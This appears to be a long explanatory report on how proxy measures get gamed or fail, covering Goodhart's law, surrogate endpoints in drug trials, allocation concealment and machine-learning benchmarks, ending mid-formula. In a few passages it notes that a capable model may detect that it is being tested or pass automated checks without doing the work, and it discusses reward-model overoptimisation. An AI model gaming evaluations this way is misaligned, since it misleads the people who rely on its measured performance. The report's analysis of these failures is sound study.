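# Gaming of proxy measures in experiments: from randomised trials to machine-learning evaluation

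## What is measured, by what rule, and who can predict it

Gaming a proxy measure means acting on a prediction of how an experiment will take its measurements, in a way that improves the recorded result more than the thing the experiment was meant to find out. In a clinical trial, a doctor who guesses which treatment comes next can pick a patient to suit it. In machine-learning evaluation, a developer can train a model on the questions it will later be tested on. Either can happen without fraud or even a conscious decision.

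A kitchen inspection has the same structure and simpler numbers. Suppose a kitchen is clean on 1 day in 20. If the health inspector announces the date of the visit, the staff make that day the clean one, and the kitchen passes every time. If the inspector picks a day at random and the staff can't know which, the kitchen passes 5% of the time, which is the share of days on which it is clean. This holds wherever in the month the clean days fall. Nobody falsifies anything when the date is public, because the kitchen is clean when the inspector looks at it. The mistake is to assume that the other 19 days are like that one.

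A second kitchen is clean every day. Both kitchens are certain to pass an announced visit, so an inspector who doesn't know which one she is in cannot tell from a pass. On a random day, the clean kitchen passes with probability 1 and the dirty one with probability 0.05, so a pass multiplies the odds that she is in the clean kitchen by 20. If she began at even odds, she can now be about 95% sure that she is in the clean one.

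The *quantity of interest* is what the inspection is meant to measure, which here is the share of days on which the kitchen is clean. The *proxy* is the recorded pass or fail, which stands in for that quantity. *Gaming* means acting on knowledge of the measurement procedure so that the proxy improves more than the quantity of interest does. Gaming often does some good. Suppose the staff never cleaned until the inspector began announcing a visit every 20 days, and then cleaned only for the visits. The announcements would raise the share of clean days from 0 to 5% and the pass rate from 0 to 100%.

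Gaming can also do harm. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of each student's grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Students now have a reason to ask questions whether or not they want the answers. The proxy, the number of questions, rises, but the extra questions are likely to disrupt the lesson and reduce learning.

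How a person can influence a measurement depends on which of three things they can predict. The *rule* is how the result will be scored. A cook who knows that the restaurant inspector's checklist covers the fridge and the sinks can leave the extractor hood greasy. The *draw* is which patient, question or day will come up, and the kitchen can predict it if the inspector announces the date. The *occasion* is the fact that a test is taking place. A waiter who recognises the inspector at the door can warn the kitchen even if nobody knew the date. This division is the report's own, not an established one. An organiser can hide one of the three and leave the others in plain view. For example, a kitchen that doesn't know when the inspector will visit can still prepare for a published checklist.

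### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general idea is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but the sentence people usually quote is not his. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, explains the origin of his own version. Around 1970 the Bank of England assigned him to find out whether incomes and interest rates could be used to predict how much money the public would want to hold. The British figures suggested that they could, and the relationship looked stable for both narrow money (M1) and M3, a broader total that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. In 1971 the Bank dropped its direct limits on bank lending and relied on interest rates instead, using this finding as one argument for the change.

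The relationship for M3 broke down within a couple of years. Lending and broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of regime, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks that were now free to compete offered such good rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relationship for M1, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, held up. In other developed countries too, by Goodhart's account, the worst breakdown almost always came in whichever total the central bank had chosen. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the paper from this period, calls the British experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

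Goodhart put the observation in a footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's own 1997 recollection leaves out "tend to". He describes the footnote as jocular, and the evidence for it came from a handful of countries in a few turbulent years.

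Goodhart's remark was about a statistical regularity that a government wanted to use to guide policy, not about cheating. The borrowers who redeposited their loans wanted to earn the difference in interest and had no reason to care about the M3 figure. They were not acting on knowledge of how the Bank measured anything, so the founding case of Goodhart's law is not gaming in the sense used here.

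Campbell's law is closer to the subject. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the design of social experiments, was concerned with the people whom an indicator judges. He held that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on the indicator become, and the more the indicator distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was an experiment from around 1970, a remedial teaching scheme in Texarkana, in the southern United States, that paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to particular items on the final test. When an outside evaluator uncovered this, they argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test.

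Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census. The vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people suspected the vote counts and trusted the census. He argued that this was because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The comparison is only suggestive, and Campbell himself called his evidence mostly anecdotal.

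The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her paper on the spread of auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* notes that she was writing about examination performance. She argued that the more a university expects a good degree class of everyone, the less well degree class distinguishes one student from another.

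The three statements make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities that fails when an authority relies on it, which can happen without bad faith from anyone. Campbell's is about people with something at stake, whose corruption of a measure increases the more heavily it is used. Strathern's doesn't specify a mechanism or relate the effect to how heavily a measure is used, so it is easy to remember but hard to test. Taken literally, it is too strong, because many targets remain somewhat informative. Manheim distinguishes the first two in much the same way, applying Campbell's to participants who exploit a metric and Goodhart's to an inference that breaks when the rules change. Manheim and Garrabrant sort such failures into four kinds and put Campbell's law nearest to the one they call adversarial, in which a second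 party has aims of its own.

Goodhart later wrote about gaming directly. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula to unmanipulated data and then publishes it, as a lender might publish a credit-scoring formula. The next group of people know the formula and can alter their own data at a cost. Suppose a characteristic has weight β in the formula, and shifting it by an amount *a* costs a person *ca*²/2, where a higher *c* makes shifting more expensive. The shift adds β*a* to the score. A person who maximises the score minus the cost chooses *a* = β/*c*, which inflates the score by β²/*c*. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, everyone shifts by half a unit and gains one point at a cost of half a point.

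In this version everyone inflates by the same amount, whatever their true value, so the ranking doesn't change, and a statistician who knows *c* can restore accuracy by subtracting β²/*c* from every score. The applicants still manipulate, because anyone who stopped would be scored below their true value, so they all incur the cost and gain nothing. If the cost depends on the size of the shift relative to the true value, people with higher values inflate by more, and the statistician has to reduce the weights instead. Both corrections work only if the cost is known and the same for everyone. If people differ in ways the statistician can't see, some bias remains, a result that Hennessy and Goodhart credit to earlier work by Frankel and Kartik. These results are all theoretical, with no data on how much people manipulate in practice.

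### A randomised trial

A randomised trial tests whether a treatment works by assigning it to patients at random. In a trial of a tablet for depression, for example, doctors first *recruit* patients who meet the entry conditions, such as a certain score on a depression scale, and who agree to take part. The researchers then *allocate* the patients, using a random procedure to assign 100 to the tablet and 100 to a dummy that looks the same. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike on average in age, severity and everything else, including things that nobody thought to record. The researchers *treat* both groups for eight weeks and then *measure* the results, usually by having a trained rater interview each patient and fill in the scale again. Finally, they *compare* the two groups.

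A trial is blind when the patients, the doctors, the raters, or all of them do not know who is getting which treatment. Blinding matters most when the measurement involves judgement, because a hopeful rater can interpret an ambiguous answer as improvement. It matters much less for outcomes that require little judgement, such as death.

The researchers should also name a *main outcome* before they see any data, for example the share of patients who have recovered by week eight. Suppose 62 of the 100 on the tablet recover and 45 of the 100 on the dummy. Chance alone could produce a gap, because the luck of the allocation might have put more of the patients who were going to recover anyway into one group. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tablet did nothing. Here it is about 0.02. (It is not the probability that the tablet does nothing, though people often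 read it that way.)

Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. This threshold sets the *false-positive rate*, the share of trials of useless treatments that appear to find an effect, at about 1 in 20. But the calculation assumes that chance alone formed the groups and that the researchers chose the comparison without looking at the results. If a recruiter steered healthier patients towards the tablet, the p-value may be small even if the tablet has no effect.

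This trial is meant to find out whether the tablet makes depressed people's lives better. The proxy is a score on a form that a rater fills in after talking to the patient.

### A machine-learning evaluation

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of written instructions. A classic evaluation follows roughly the same steps as a trial. The developers collect examples, such as photographs labelled with their contents, and split them at random into *training data* and a *held-out test set*. They train the model only on the training data. Then they run it on the test set and calculate a *score*, typically the percentage it gets right. They compare that score with those of other models, often on a public ranking called a *leaderboard*.

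The held-out set is like exam questions that the students haven't seen. A model can memorise its training examples and be useless on new ones, so its score on the training data is a poor guide to how well it will do elsewhere. Its score on unseen examples is a fair estimate of how it will do on further examples of the same sort, within sampling error. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead on a test of that size is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

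A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which many developers use to compare their models. The classic procedure splits one dataset at random into training and test data, which guarantees that the test questions are absent from the training data. But developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and then test them on benchmarks that somebody else wrote and quite possibly put on the web. Someone therefore has to check whether the training data contains the test questions.

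Scoring methods also vary. A multiple-choice benchmark has an answer key, while a programming benchmark may run the model's code against automatic checks and count it as correct if they pass. In the programming case, the quantity of interest is whether the model can fix software, and the proxy is whether the checks passed. A medical trial usually measures each outcome once, for one purpose, whereas developers run the same benchmark repeatedly and can look at the score each time before deciding what to do next.

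### Who can act on the procedure

Several people can influence a trial. The *recruiter* decides whom to approach and when, and so gains the most from predicting which treatment the next patient will get. The *rater* knows the rule, including the score a patient needs to enter the trial. *Patients* may know it too, and may want a place badly enough to describe their symptoms to fit. Once in the trial, they may work out from the side effects which treatment they are on. An *analyst* who can choose the outcome or the method after seeing the data doesn't need to predict the rule, and can pick one that gives the wanted answer. The *sponsor*, often the company that makes the drug, helps to choose the main outcome and may influence what gets published.

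In machine learning, the same *developer* often gathers the training data, chooses which version of the model to submit, runs the test and announces the result. The remaining party is the *model itself*, which receives the wording of the task, the file names and sometimes the scoring program. Unlike a drug in a trial, a sufficiently capable model can use this information to infer that it is being tested, or to find a way to pass the checks without doing the work.

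## How a proxy fails with and without gaming

A proxy can differ from the quantity of interest even when nobody is trying to influence it. The student with the top mark in a large exam is usually good at the subject and was usually also lucky that day, so the mark overstates her ability even though she did nothing wrong. Anyone measuring how much gaming occurs has to exclude failures like this first, or they will mistake luck for cheating.

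Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by what breaks the link between the proxy and the *regulator*'s goal. The regulator is whoever uses the proxy to choose between things or to change them.

The *regressional* variant arises because the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest scores selects for high noise as well as for the goal. In the *extremal* variant, very high scores occur under conditions so unlike the ordinary ones that the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so its readings predict damage well on most days but badly in a hurricane. Sometimes the relationship changes at a certain point, as it does with the gauge. It may also have been a curve all along, which the regulator fitted with a straight line because every observation came from a stretch that looked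 straight. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, compares the extremal variant to extrapolation and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change is sharp.

In the *causal* variant, the regulator's intervention changes the relationship. If engineers use a model of wind speeds to site windmills and build enough of them in one area, the windmills may alter the wind. Similarly, marks on two tests may be correlated partly because some students are better at taking tests. Coaching everyone in test-taking removes much of that difference, so a mark on one test becomes a poorer guide to the mark on the other.

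The *adversarial* variant involves somebody else, an agent with different aims who acts on the regulator's choice of measure. The standard story is that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras in order to kill them. (Manheim and Garrabrant are careful to call this a supposed event.)

Only the adversarial variant requires an agent who responds to the measure. The regressional and extremal variants require only selection, and the causal variant requires an intervention by the regulator but no one who reacts to it. The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on whether the regulator or another agent does it. When a teacher raises the grades in her own register, the failure is causal if she was using them to find out how much the class had learned, and adversarial if a head teacher judges her by them. The distinction is less clear in clinical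 trials, because a drug company often runs the trial that determines whether it can sell the drug.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about an earlier version of the scheme, argues that the adversarial category is too broad and is defined by who is involved, while the other categories are statistical. Manheim replied in the discussion that every failure with several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. For example, an agent can add noise in its own favour or push a score into an extreme range. If he is right, nobody can tell from the score alone whether it was gamed or is wrong for innocent reasons.

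The categories can easily overlap, as an example from machine learning shows. Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people will prefer. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, the reward model may learn to give credit for length. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers then gets longer ones that are no better. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this failure causal but expect it to behave much like the regressional variant in their data. This fits Manheim and Garrabrant's view that, as long as the regulator only selects, a mistake about causes does no more than worsen the regressional or extremal problem.

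### The luck in a high score

The regressional variant looks the most like gaming to a casual observer, and it is simple to calculate. Let the score *U* be the sum of a true value *V* and an error *X*, which are independent and follow the same bell curve with mean zero. If someone scores *u*, then *V* and *X* must add up to *u*. Because they have the same distribution, their expected contributions are equal, so the expected true value is *u*/2.

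In an exam where ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and luck adds or subtracts marks with the same standard deviation, a student who gets 80 is 30 marks above average. About 15 of those marks probably come from ability. If she resits, the best forecast of her mark is 65, and a drop of that size is no evidence that she cheated the first time.

When the true value *V* and the error *X* follow bell curves of different widths, the expected true value is *u* multiplied by the variance of *V* and divided by the sum of the variances of *V* and *X*. If the error has a third of the variance of the true value, the student's expected true lead is three quarters of her measured lead.

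*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat, since the regulator can use Bayes' rule to correct for it, while Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because an examiner who knows the two variances can correct the estimates by halving every student's distance from the average, but still can't tell which of the students who scored 80 were lucky. The student with the highest mark is still the best choice after the correction.

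*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* goes further and denies that this is Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average, a coach who picks by height alone will miss the best player, but height is as good a guide among the tall as it was before anyone used it. This is a fair point about the average, but a proxy is less useful for choosing between finalists. In the exam above, the correlation between marks and ability is about 0.71 across all students but only about 0.3 among those with the top 1% of marks, because their marks are close together.

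All of this assumes that errors become rare very quickly as they get larger. On a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. An extreme score is therefore most likely to combine a fairly large true value with a fairly large error, because a gigantic amount of either is so improbable. An error is *heavy-tailed* if gigantic values are uncommon but far less rare than they would be on a bell curve.

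Suppose that the examiners measure ability perfectly, again with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, except that on one paper in 1,000 a clerk adds 50 marks by mistake. About 4% of the students with more than 70 marks have a clerical error, and the group's average ability is about 73. Almost all the students with more than 100 marks have a clerical error, and their average ability is about 58. A college that wanted able students would therefore do much better to admit everyone above 70 than only those above 100. The clerk's mistakes are all the same size, so a high enough threshold would exclude most of them. If there were mistakes of every size, with bigger ones only slightly rarer, raising the threshold would never help.

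*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proves a general version. If the true value and the error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value falls back toward the population average as selection gets stricter. If the error's tail is light enough, stricter selection keeps raising the expected true value. In an intermediate case, value and error are equally heavy-tailed. The expected true value is still half the score, *u*/2, but nearly every high score is either almost all value or almost all error, so *u*/2 is a poor estimate for almost any individual.

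Readers of the post objected that it is implausible for value and error to be independent, and a counterexample in the discussion shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that people within one standard deviation of average get a bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 2, and that the test measures everyone else perfectly. A perfectly measured person needs a true value of 6 to score 6, which is about a one-in-a-billion event, while someone one standard deviation above average needs only an error of 5. The very high scorers are then nearly all people near the average with big errors, even though none of the errors are heavy-tailed.

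Selecting on a proxy can also harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise this and related work as showing that optimising the measure stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues also argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't find out in advance which situation they are in, because nobody can write the true goal down as a formula. Medical researchers can at least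 measure the true outcome eventually, by waiting and counting deaths.

### Premature heartbeats

A *surrogate endpoint* is a trial outcome, such as tumour growth, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The best-known example of one failing comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent premature beats. Certain drugs suppressed these beats, but nobody knew whether this saved lives, as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledges. CAST was designed to find out.

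The trial took patients who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry record, doctors at 27 centres gave these patients an unblinded trial run of the drugs from June 1987 and kept only those who responded. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required suppression at 80–90%. The investigators then assigned the responders at random, and double-blind, to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo, so the drugs had already succeeded on the proxy in every patient who reached the comparison. By the spring of 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and randomised 1,727.

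On 11 April 1989 the safety board reviewed the interim results. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* says the board found, "to its surprise", that 56 of the 730 patients taking two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died or suffered a cardiac arrest. The investigators stopped both drugs that month. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The risk of death was about 2.4 times as high on the drugs.

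A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators changed the entry rules for this second stage to enrol patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They stopped the second stage early, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is mostly a causal failure. The link between premature beats and death came from observing patients, and plausibly exists because a damaged heart produces both. Suppressing the beats does not repair the damage, which would explain why the drugs did no good but not why they caused extra deaths in CAST. The drugs must also have had some harmful effect that the count of premature beats did not capture, and the classification does little to explain that harm.

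Gaming played no part in this failure, because the patients' hearts would have responded to the drugs in the same way whatever anyone knew about how the trial was scored.

### Shrinking tumours

Cancer trials give a less clear example. When companies seek approval for drugs against solid tumours, the main outcome in their trials is usually the *response rate*, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount on scans. In December 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave accelerated approval to olaparib for ovarian cancer in patients with inherited BRCA mutations. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate while it runs a further trial to confirm the benefit.

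*Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* (Zettler, 2025) reports that the evidence for olaparib in 2014 was the response rate in a study of 137 patients, all of whom took the drug. The confirmatory trial, SOLO-3, randomised 266 patients 2:1 to olaparib or a chemotherapy of the doctor's choice. Zettler reports that olaparib had a negative effect on overall survival and that the company later voluntarily withdrew it for this use.

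It is hard to say which variant this was. Zettler notes that toxicity can kill patients or interrupt their treatment, so a drug may shrink tumours and still shorten lives, which would be a causal failure like that of CAST. Luck may also have contributed. Zettler cites an analysis of FDA cancer approvals between 2000 and 2022 in which smaller trials and trials without an active comparator reported larger effects. This pattern would appear if approval tends to go to drugs that were lucky in their trials, though other explanations are possible. Part of the problem also falls outside the classification, because a response rate without a comparison group can't show whether the patients would have lived longer on chemotherapy.

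### What validating a surrogate requires

Premature heartbeats had passed the obvious check, because patients who had more of them died more often. This correlation between patients means that the surrogate helps to predict who will die. But to rely on it in a trial, researchers need to know whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more.

To check whether a treatment's effect on a surrogate predicts its effect on survival, researchers collect past trials and record both effects for each one. They plot each trial as a point on a graph and calculate the correlation, *R*, across the points. A surrogate can correlate strongly with survival across patients even if the treatment effects correlate weakly across trials. *Bedside implications of the use of surrogate endpoints*, a review of cancer surrogates, describes the correlation across trials as often moderate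 to low.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) sets cut-offs for this correlation. It considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for *R* is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper limit is at most 0.70 (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*). Squaring *R* gives the share of the variation in survival effects that is associated with the surrogate effects, which is about 72% at 0.85 and 49% at 0.70.

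This is a demanding standard. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2025), in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, looked at how companies justified surrogates to NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England and Wales should pay for. One of the best-supported submissions, for nivolumab in lung cancer, reported a correlation across trials of 0.864 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.99). The lower limit is below 0.85, so even this surrogate would miss IQWiG's top grade.

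Most submissions contained far less. Of 47 cancer appraisals between February 2022 and May 2023, 18 used surrogates, 37 in total. The companies offered evidence from randomised trials for 11 surrogates, observational studies for 7, clinical opinion for 12, and nothing for 7. They calculated how large a survival benefit to expect from the effect on the surrogate in only two cases. One of these used a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real effect on survival. For that cancer, a drug had to cut the rate of recurrence or death to below 0.77 times the rate in the comparison group, and the company's drug had cut it to 0.57 times.

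### The case for surrogates

Surrogates make trials smaller, cheaper and shorter. The usual reason companies gave NICE for using one was that too few patients had died yet for a survival analysis. However, the argument that surrogates make trials smaller is stronger than the argument that they save time. The amount of time saved is disputed, and van de Weerdt and colleagues cite an empirical analysis that found it to be fairly limited.

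Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, simulated trials of cancer screening, using diagnosis at an advanced stage as a surrogate for death from the cancer. In one set of simulations, screening by design saved lives only by catching cancers earlier, which made the surrogate perfect. Averaged over several cancers, *power*, the probability that a trial detects an effect that exists, was 76% for advanced stage and 37% for mortality.

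So at least 39% of the simulated trials found a significant effect on the surrogate and none on mortality, although the surrogate was perfect. A single trial with such results therefore can't refute a surrogate. Sasieni and colleagues apply this point to a large British trial of ovarian cancer screening, which found fewer of the most advanced cancers but no reduction in deaths. The trial may have been too small or too short to detect the deaths that screening prevented, so it didn't prove, as critics often say it did, that advanced stage is a poor surrogate. That explanation doesn't fit CAST, which detected an increase in deaths.

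The simulation also casts doubt on the correlation test. The perfect surrogate had an average correlation of only 0.61 across trials, while a useless surrogate, for which screening moved cancers to an earlier stage without making them any less deadly, had a correlation of 0.41. Deaths are few, so chance makes each trial's estimate noisy and weakens the correlation even when the surrogate is perfect. Chance can also produce a correlation when the surrogate is useless, because a group that happens to include fewer people with advanced cancer will also have fewer deaths. An estimate of 0.61 is below IQWiG's threshold for rejecting a surrogate, but IQWiG applies that threshold to the upper confidence limit, so it would reject the surrogate only if the confidence interval were narrow.

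Sasieni and colleagues would rather test the causal explanation directly, for example by checking whether cancers that screening can detect are as curable as others at the same stage. They use a thought experiment to show why. If screening works, trials with higher attendance will prevent more deaths, so attendance will correlate almost perfectly with lives saved. But if a health service were so overloaded that nobody who tested positive was diagnosed before symptoms appeared, screening would save no one, however high the attendance.

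Their simulations cover screening but not drugs, and leave out surrogates that capture part of a treatment's effect, which may be the most common kind. They show that a low correlation from a handful of noisy trials is weak evidence against a surrogate, but they don't justify accepting one with no evidence at all, as the companies behind 7 of NICE's 37 were asking NICE to do.

### Choosing the endpoint and reading the scans

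A sponsor that can predict how a regulator will judge its drug can game the surrogate. Between 2002 and 2021 the FDA approved cancer therapies 176 times on the basis of single-arm trials, and Zettler reports that response rate was the supporting endpoint for 173 of those approvals. A company that expects its drug to shrink tumours without prolonging life therefore has a good reason to make response rate the main outcome, and doing so for that reason would be gaming. But a company with a drug for a very rare cancer might make the same choice because a survival trial would take decades to recruit enough patients, and the two protocols would look the same.

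The choice of comparison can matter as much. Van de Weerdt and colleagues discuss COU-AA-302, a trial of the drug abiraterone in men with advanced prostate cancer. Their cancers took a median of 16.5 months to progress on scans, against 8.3 months on placebo, while the difference in survival had not reached the trial's threshold for success. The authors object that the control group should have received docetaxel, the standard chemotherapy for men with symptoms, and that slower progression than on placebo was obvious in advance and uninformative. They make a case that the design favoured the drug. They don't show that anyone chose it for that reason. (A sponsor that changes the main outcome after seeing the data has left much less room for an innocent explanation.)

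The investigators who read the scans can also bias the result. In an open-label trial, they know which treatment the patient is on, how the patient has been feeling and how much shrinkage counts as a response, and they have some discretion over which tumours to measure. The usual safeguard is *blinded independent central review*, in which outside specialists read the same scans without that knowledge. In a trial of sonidegib for skin cancer, the investigators found a response rate of 71%, while the central reviewers found 58%.

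Zettler checked whether such gaps are typical. She took the 20 drugs for solid tumours that the FDA approved on response rate between January 2020 and June 2024, which gave 31 pairs of readings because some trials had several patient groups. The investigators' figure was higher in 15 pairs, the central reviewers' was higher in 14, and 2 were identical. The pooled odds ratio was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.11), where 1 means no difference, and the correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.96. Dello Russo and colleagues had earlier found that investigators significantly overestimated response. Zettler attributes that finding partly to the earlier analysis apparently giving small and large trials equal weight.

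The result is reassuring, but less so than it looks. As Zettler points out, every trial in the sample had succeeded, and in 17 of the 20, success was judged on the central reviewers' figure. Trials selected for a high central reading tend to be ones where that reading was lucky, as with the exam marks, and this could hide some optimism among the investigators. The investigators may also have been more careful because they knew that someone would check their readings.

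Such a sample leaves out trials like KEYNOTE-695, a melanoma trial whose protocol required a response rate of at least 17%. The trial failed because the central reviewers found a rate of 10.2%. It would have passed if the main outcome had been the investigators' reading, which was 18.8%.

### A test for hard cases

It helps to ask whether any such gap would shrink if the patients, treatment and scoring stayed the same but nobody involved could predict the rule, the draw or the occasion. The lucky student's mark would still be 15 too high, encainide and flecainide would still have suppressed premature beats and killed people, and a wrong answer in a benchmark's key would still be wrong. But a rater could not nudge a patient's score up to the minimum for entering a trial without knowing that minimum.

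The reward model that gives credit for length is harder to classify, because it depends on how the developers use it. If they generate a hundred answers and keep the one with the highest score, the answers were written before any scoring, so foresight played no part and the gap comes from selection. If they train the language model on the scores, it starts writing longer answers because the scoring rewards length. This counts as gaming, even if nothing in the process amounts to foresight, because a different scoring rule would have led to different answers. The size of the gap won't show which of the two happened. According to a comment in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Gao and colleagues found that training and selection overshot at the same relative rate.

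The disagreement between the investigators and the central panel in KEYNOTE-695 could have arisen with or without gaming. Two honest specialists can disagree about a scan because they measured different tumours, and blinding would not prevent that. It would, however, stop an investigator's hopes for a patient from favouring a treatment. To separate the two causes, a second central panel, equally blind, could read the same scans. If the two panels differed from each other by about as much as the investigators differed from the first panel, and just as often in either direction, there would be no disagreement left to attribute to gaming.

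## Guessing the next treatment in a randomised trial

In early trials, recruiters could easily foresee which treatment the next patient would get. Doctors commonly used *alternation*, giving every other patient the new treatment and the rest the usual one, so anyone who remembered the last allocation knew the next. In a test of a diphtheria serum published in 1898, the Danish physician Johannes Fibiger alternated treatments by day of admission. A history of random allocation in the James Lind Library, a website about the testing of medical treatments, suggests that doctors may have preferred alternation to drawing lots because patients could see that it was fair.

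A British trial of a serum for lobar pneumonia was supposed to assign patients to serum or control alternately, but evidence emerged that doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control group so as not to waste serum on them. Older patients were presumably more likely to die with or without serum, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. In 1933 the Medical Research Council asked the statistician Austin Bradford Hill to review the draft report. The Council's secretary thought Hill's review so damning that he refused to release it even to the doctors who had run the trial, and it has since disappeared.

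Hill later designed the allocation for the Council's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948 and usually regarded as the first modern randomised trial. Paludan-Müller, Laursen and Hróbjartsson (2016), in *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials*, describe its two precautions. Hill drew up a random sequence for each sex at each hospital, and the organisers put the details in sealed envelopes marked only with a number and the name of the hospital. The envelopes provided *allocation concealment*, keeping the next allocation unknown to recruiters until the patient was irrevocably in the trial. If recruiters had been able to see the random sequence, they could have exploited it as easily as alternation.

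Historians disagree about why Hill made the change. Most used to say that he had adopted the theory of Ronald Fisher, who showed that random allocation turns even unknown differences between groups into chance differences that a statistician can allow for. More recent work, based partly on Hill's statements, holds that he simply wanted to stop doctors from choosing which patients got which treatment. The article in the James Lind Library accepts this but argues that Hill's statistical education led him to undervalue Fisher's theory. However, in his 1937 textbook, four years after the pneumonia review, Hill assured readers that no bias could enter through alternation, and he didn't remove that advice until the 1955 edition.

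Fisher's statistics require a properly random sequence of treatments. Stopping doctors from choosing which patients get which treatment also requires that they can't predict the sequence, and many randomly generated sequences are fairly easy to predict.

### Blocks of four

*Simple randomisation* is like tossing a coin for each patient. It can leave the groups unequal in size, so researchers often use *permuted blocks*, which are short runs of allocations in random order with equal numbers of each treatment. With a tablet (T) and a dummy (D), a block of four has six equally likely orders: TTDD, TDTD, TDDT, DTTD, DTDT and DDTT. If the trial is not blind, the recruiter learns each patient's treatment after enrolling them and can keep count.

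In 1957 the statisticians David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges analysed how well such a recruiter could guess the next treatment. Her best strategy is to guess the treatment used less often so far, and to toss a coin when the numbers are equal. Bruce, Ogollah and colleagues call this "backing the loser" in *Balance and Predictability in randomisation*.

For the first patient in a block of four, she is right half the time. Suppose that patient gets the tablet. The three remaining places contain two dummies and one tablet, so she guesses the dummy for the second patient and is right with probability 2/3. There is a 1/3 chance that the first two patients get the same treatment, and then she knows the rest of the block. Otherwise one tablet and one dummy remain, and she has to guess the third allocation at random. Her chance of being right about the third patient is therefore 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) =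 2/3. She always knows the fourth allocation. On average, she makes 0.5 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2.83 correct guesses out of 4, or 71%.

A similar argument works for blocks of any size. Take a block of 2*b* patients, with *b* on each treatment, and follow the gap between the two counts. The gap is zero at the start and at the end, so *b* allocations narrow it and *b* widen it. The recruiter always bets on the gap narrowing, so she gets all *b* of the narrowing allocations right. She gets the widening ones wrong, except that when the counts are tied she tosses a coin and is right half the time. She therefore expects *b* correct guesses plus half the expected number of ties, including the tie at the start but not the one at the end. If C(2*b*, *b*) is the number of possible orders, the expected number of ties is 4^*b* / C(2*b*, *b*) − 1, and the expected number of correct guesses is:

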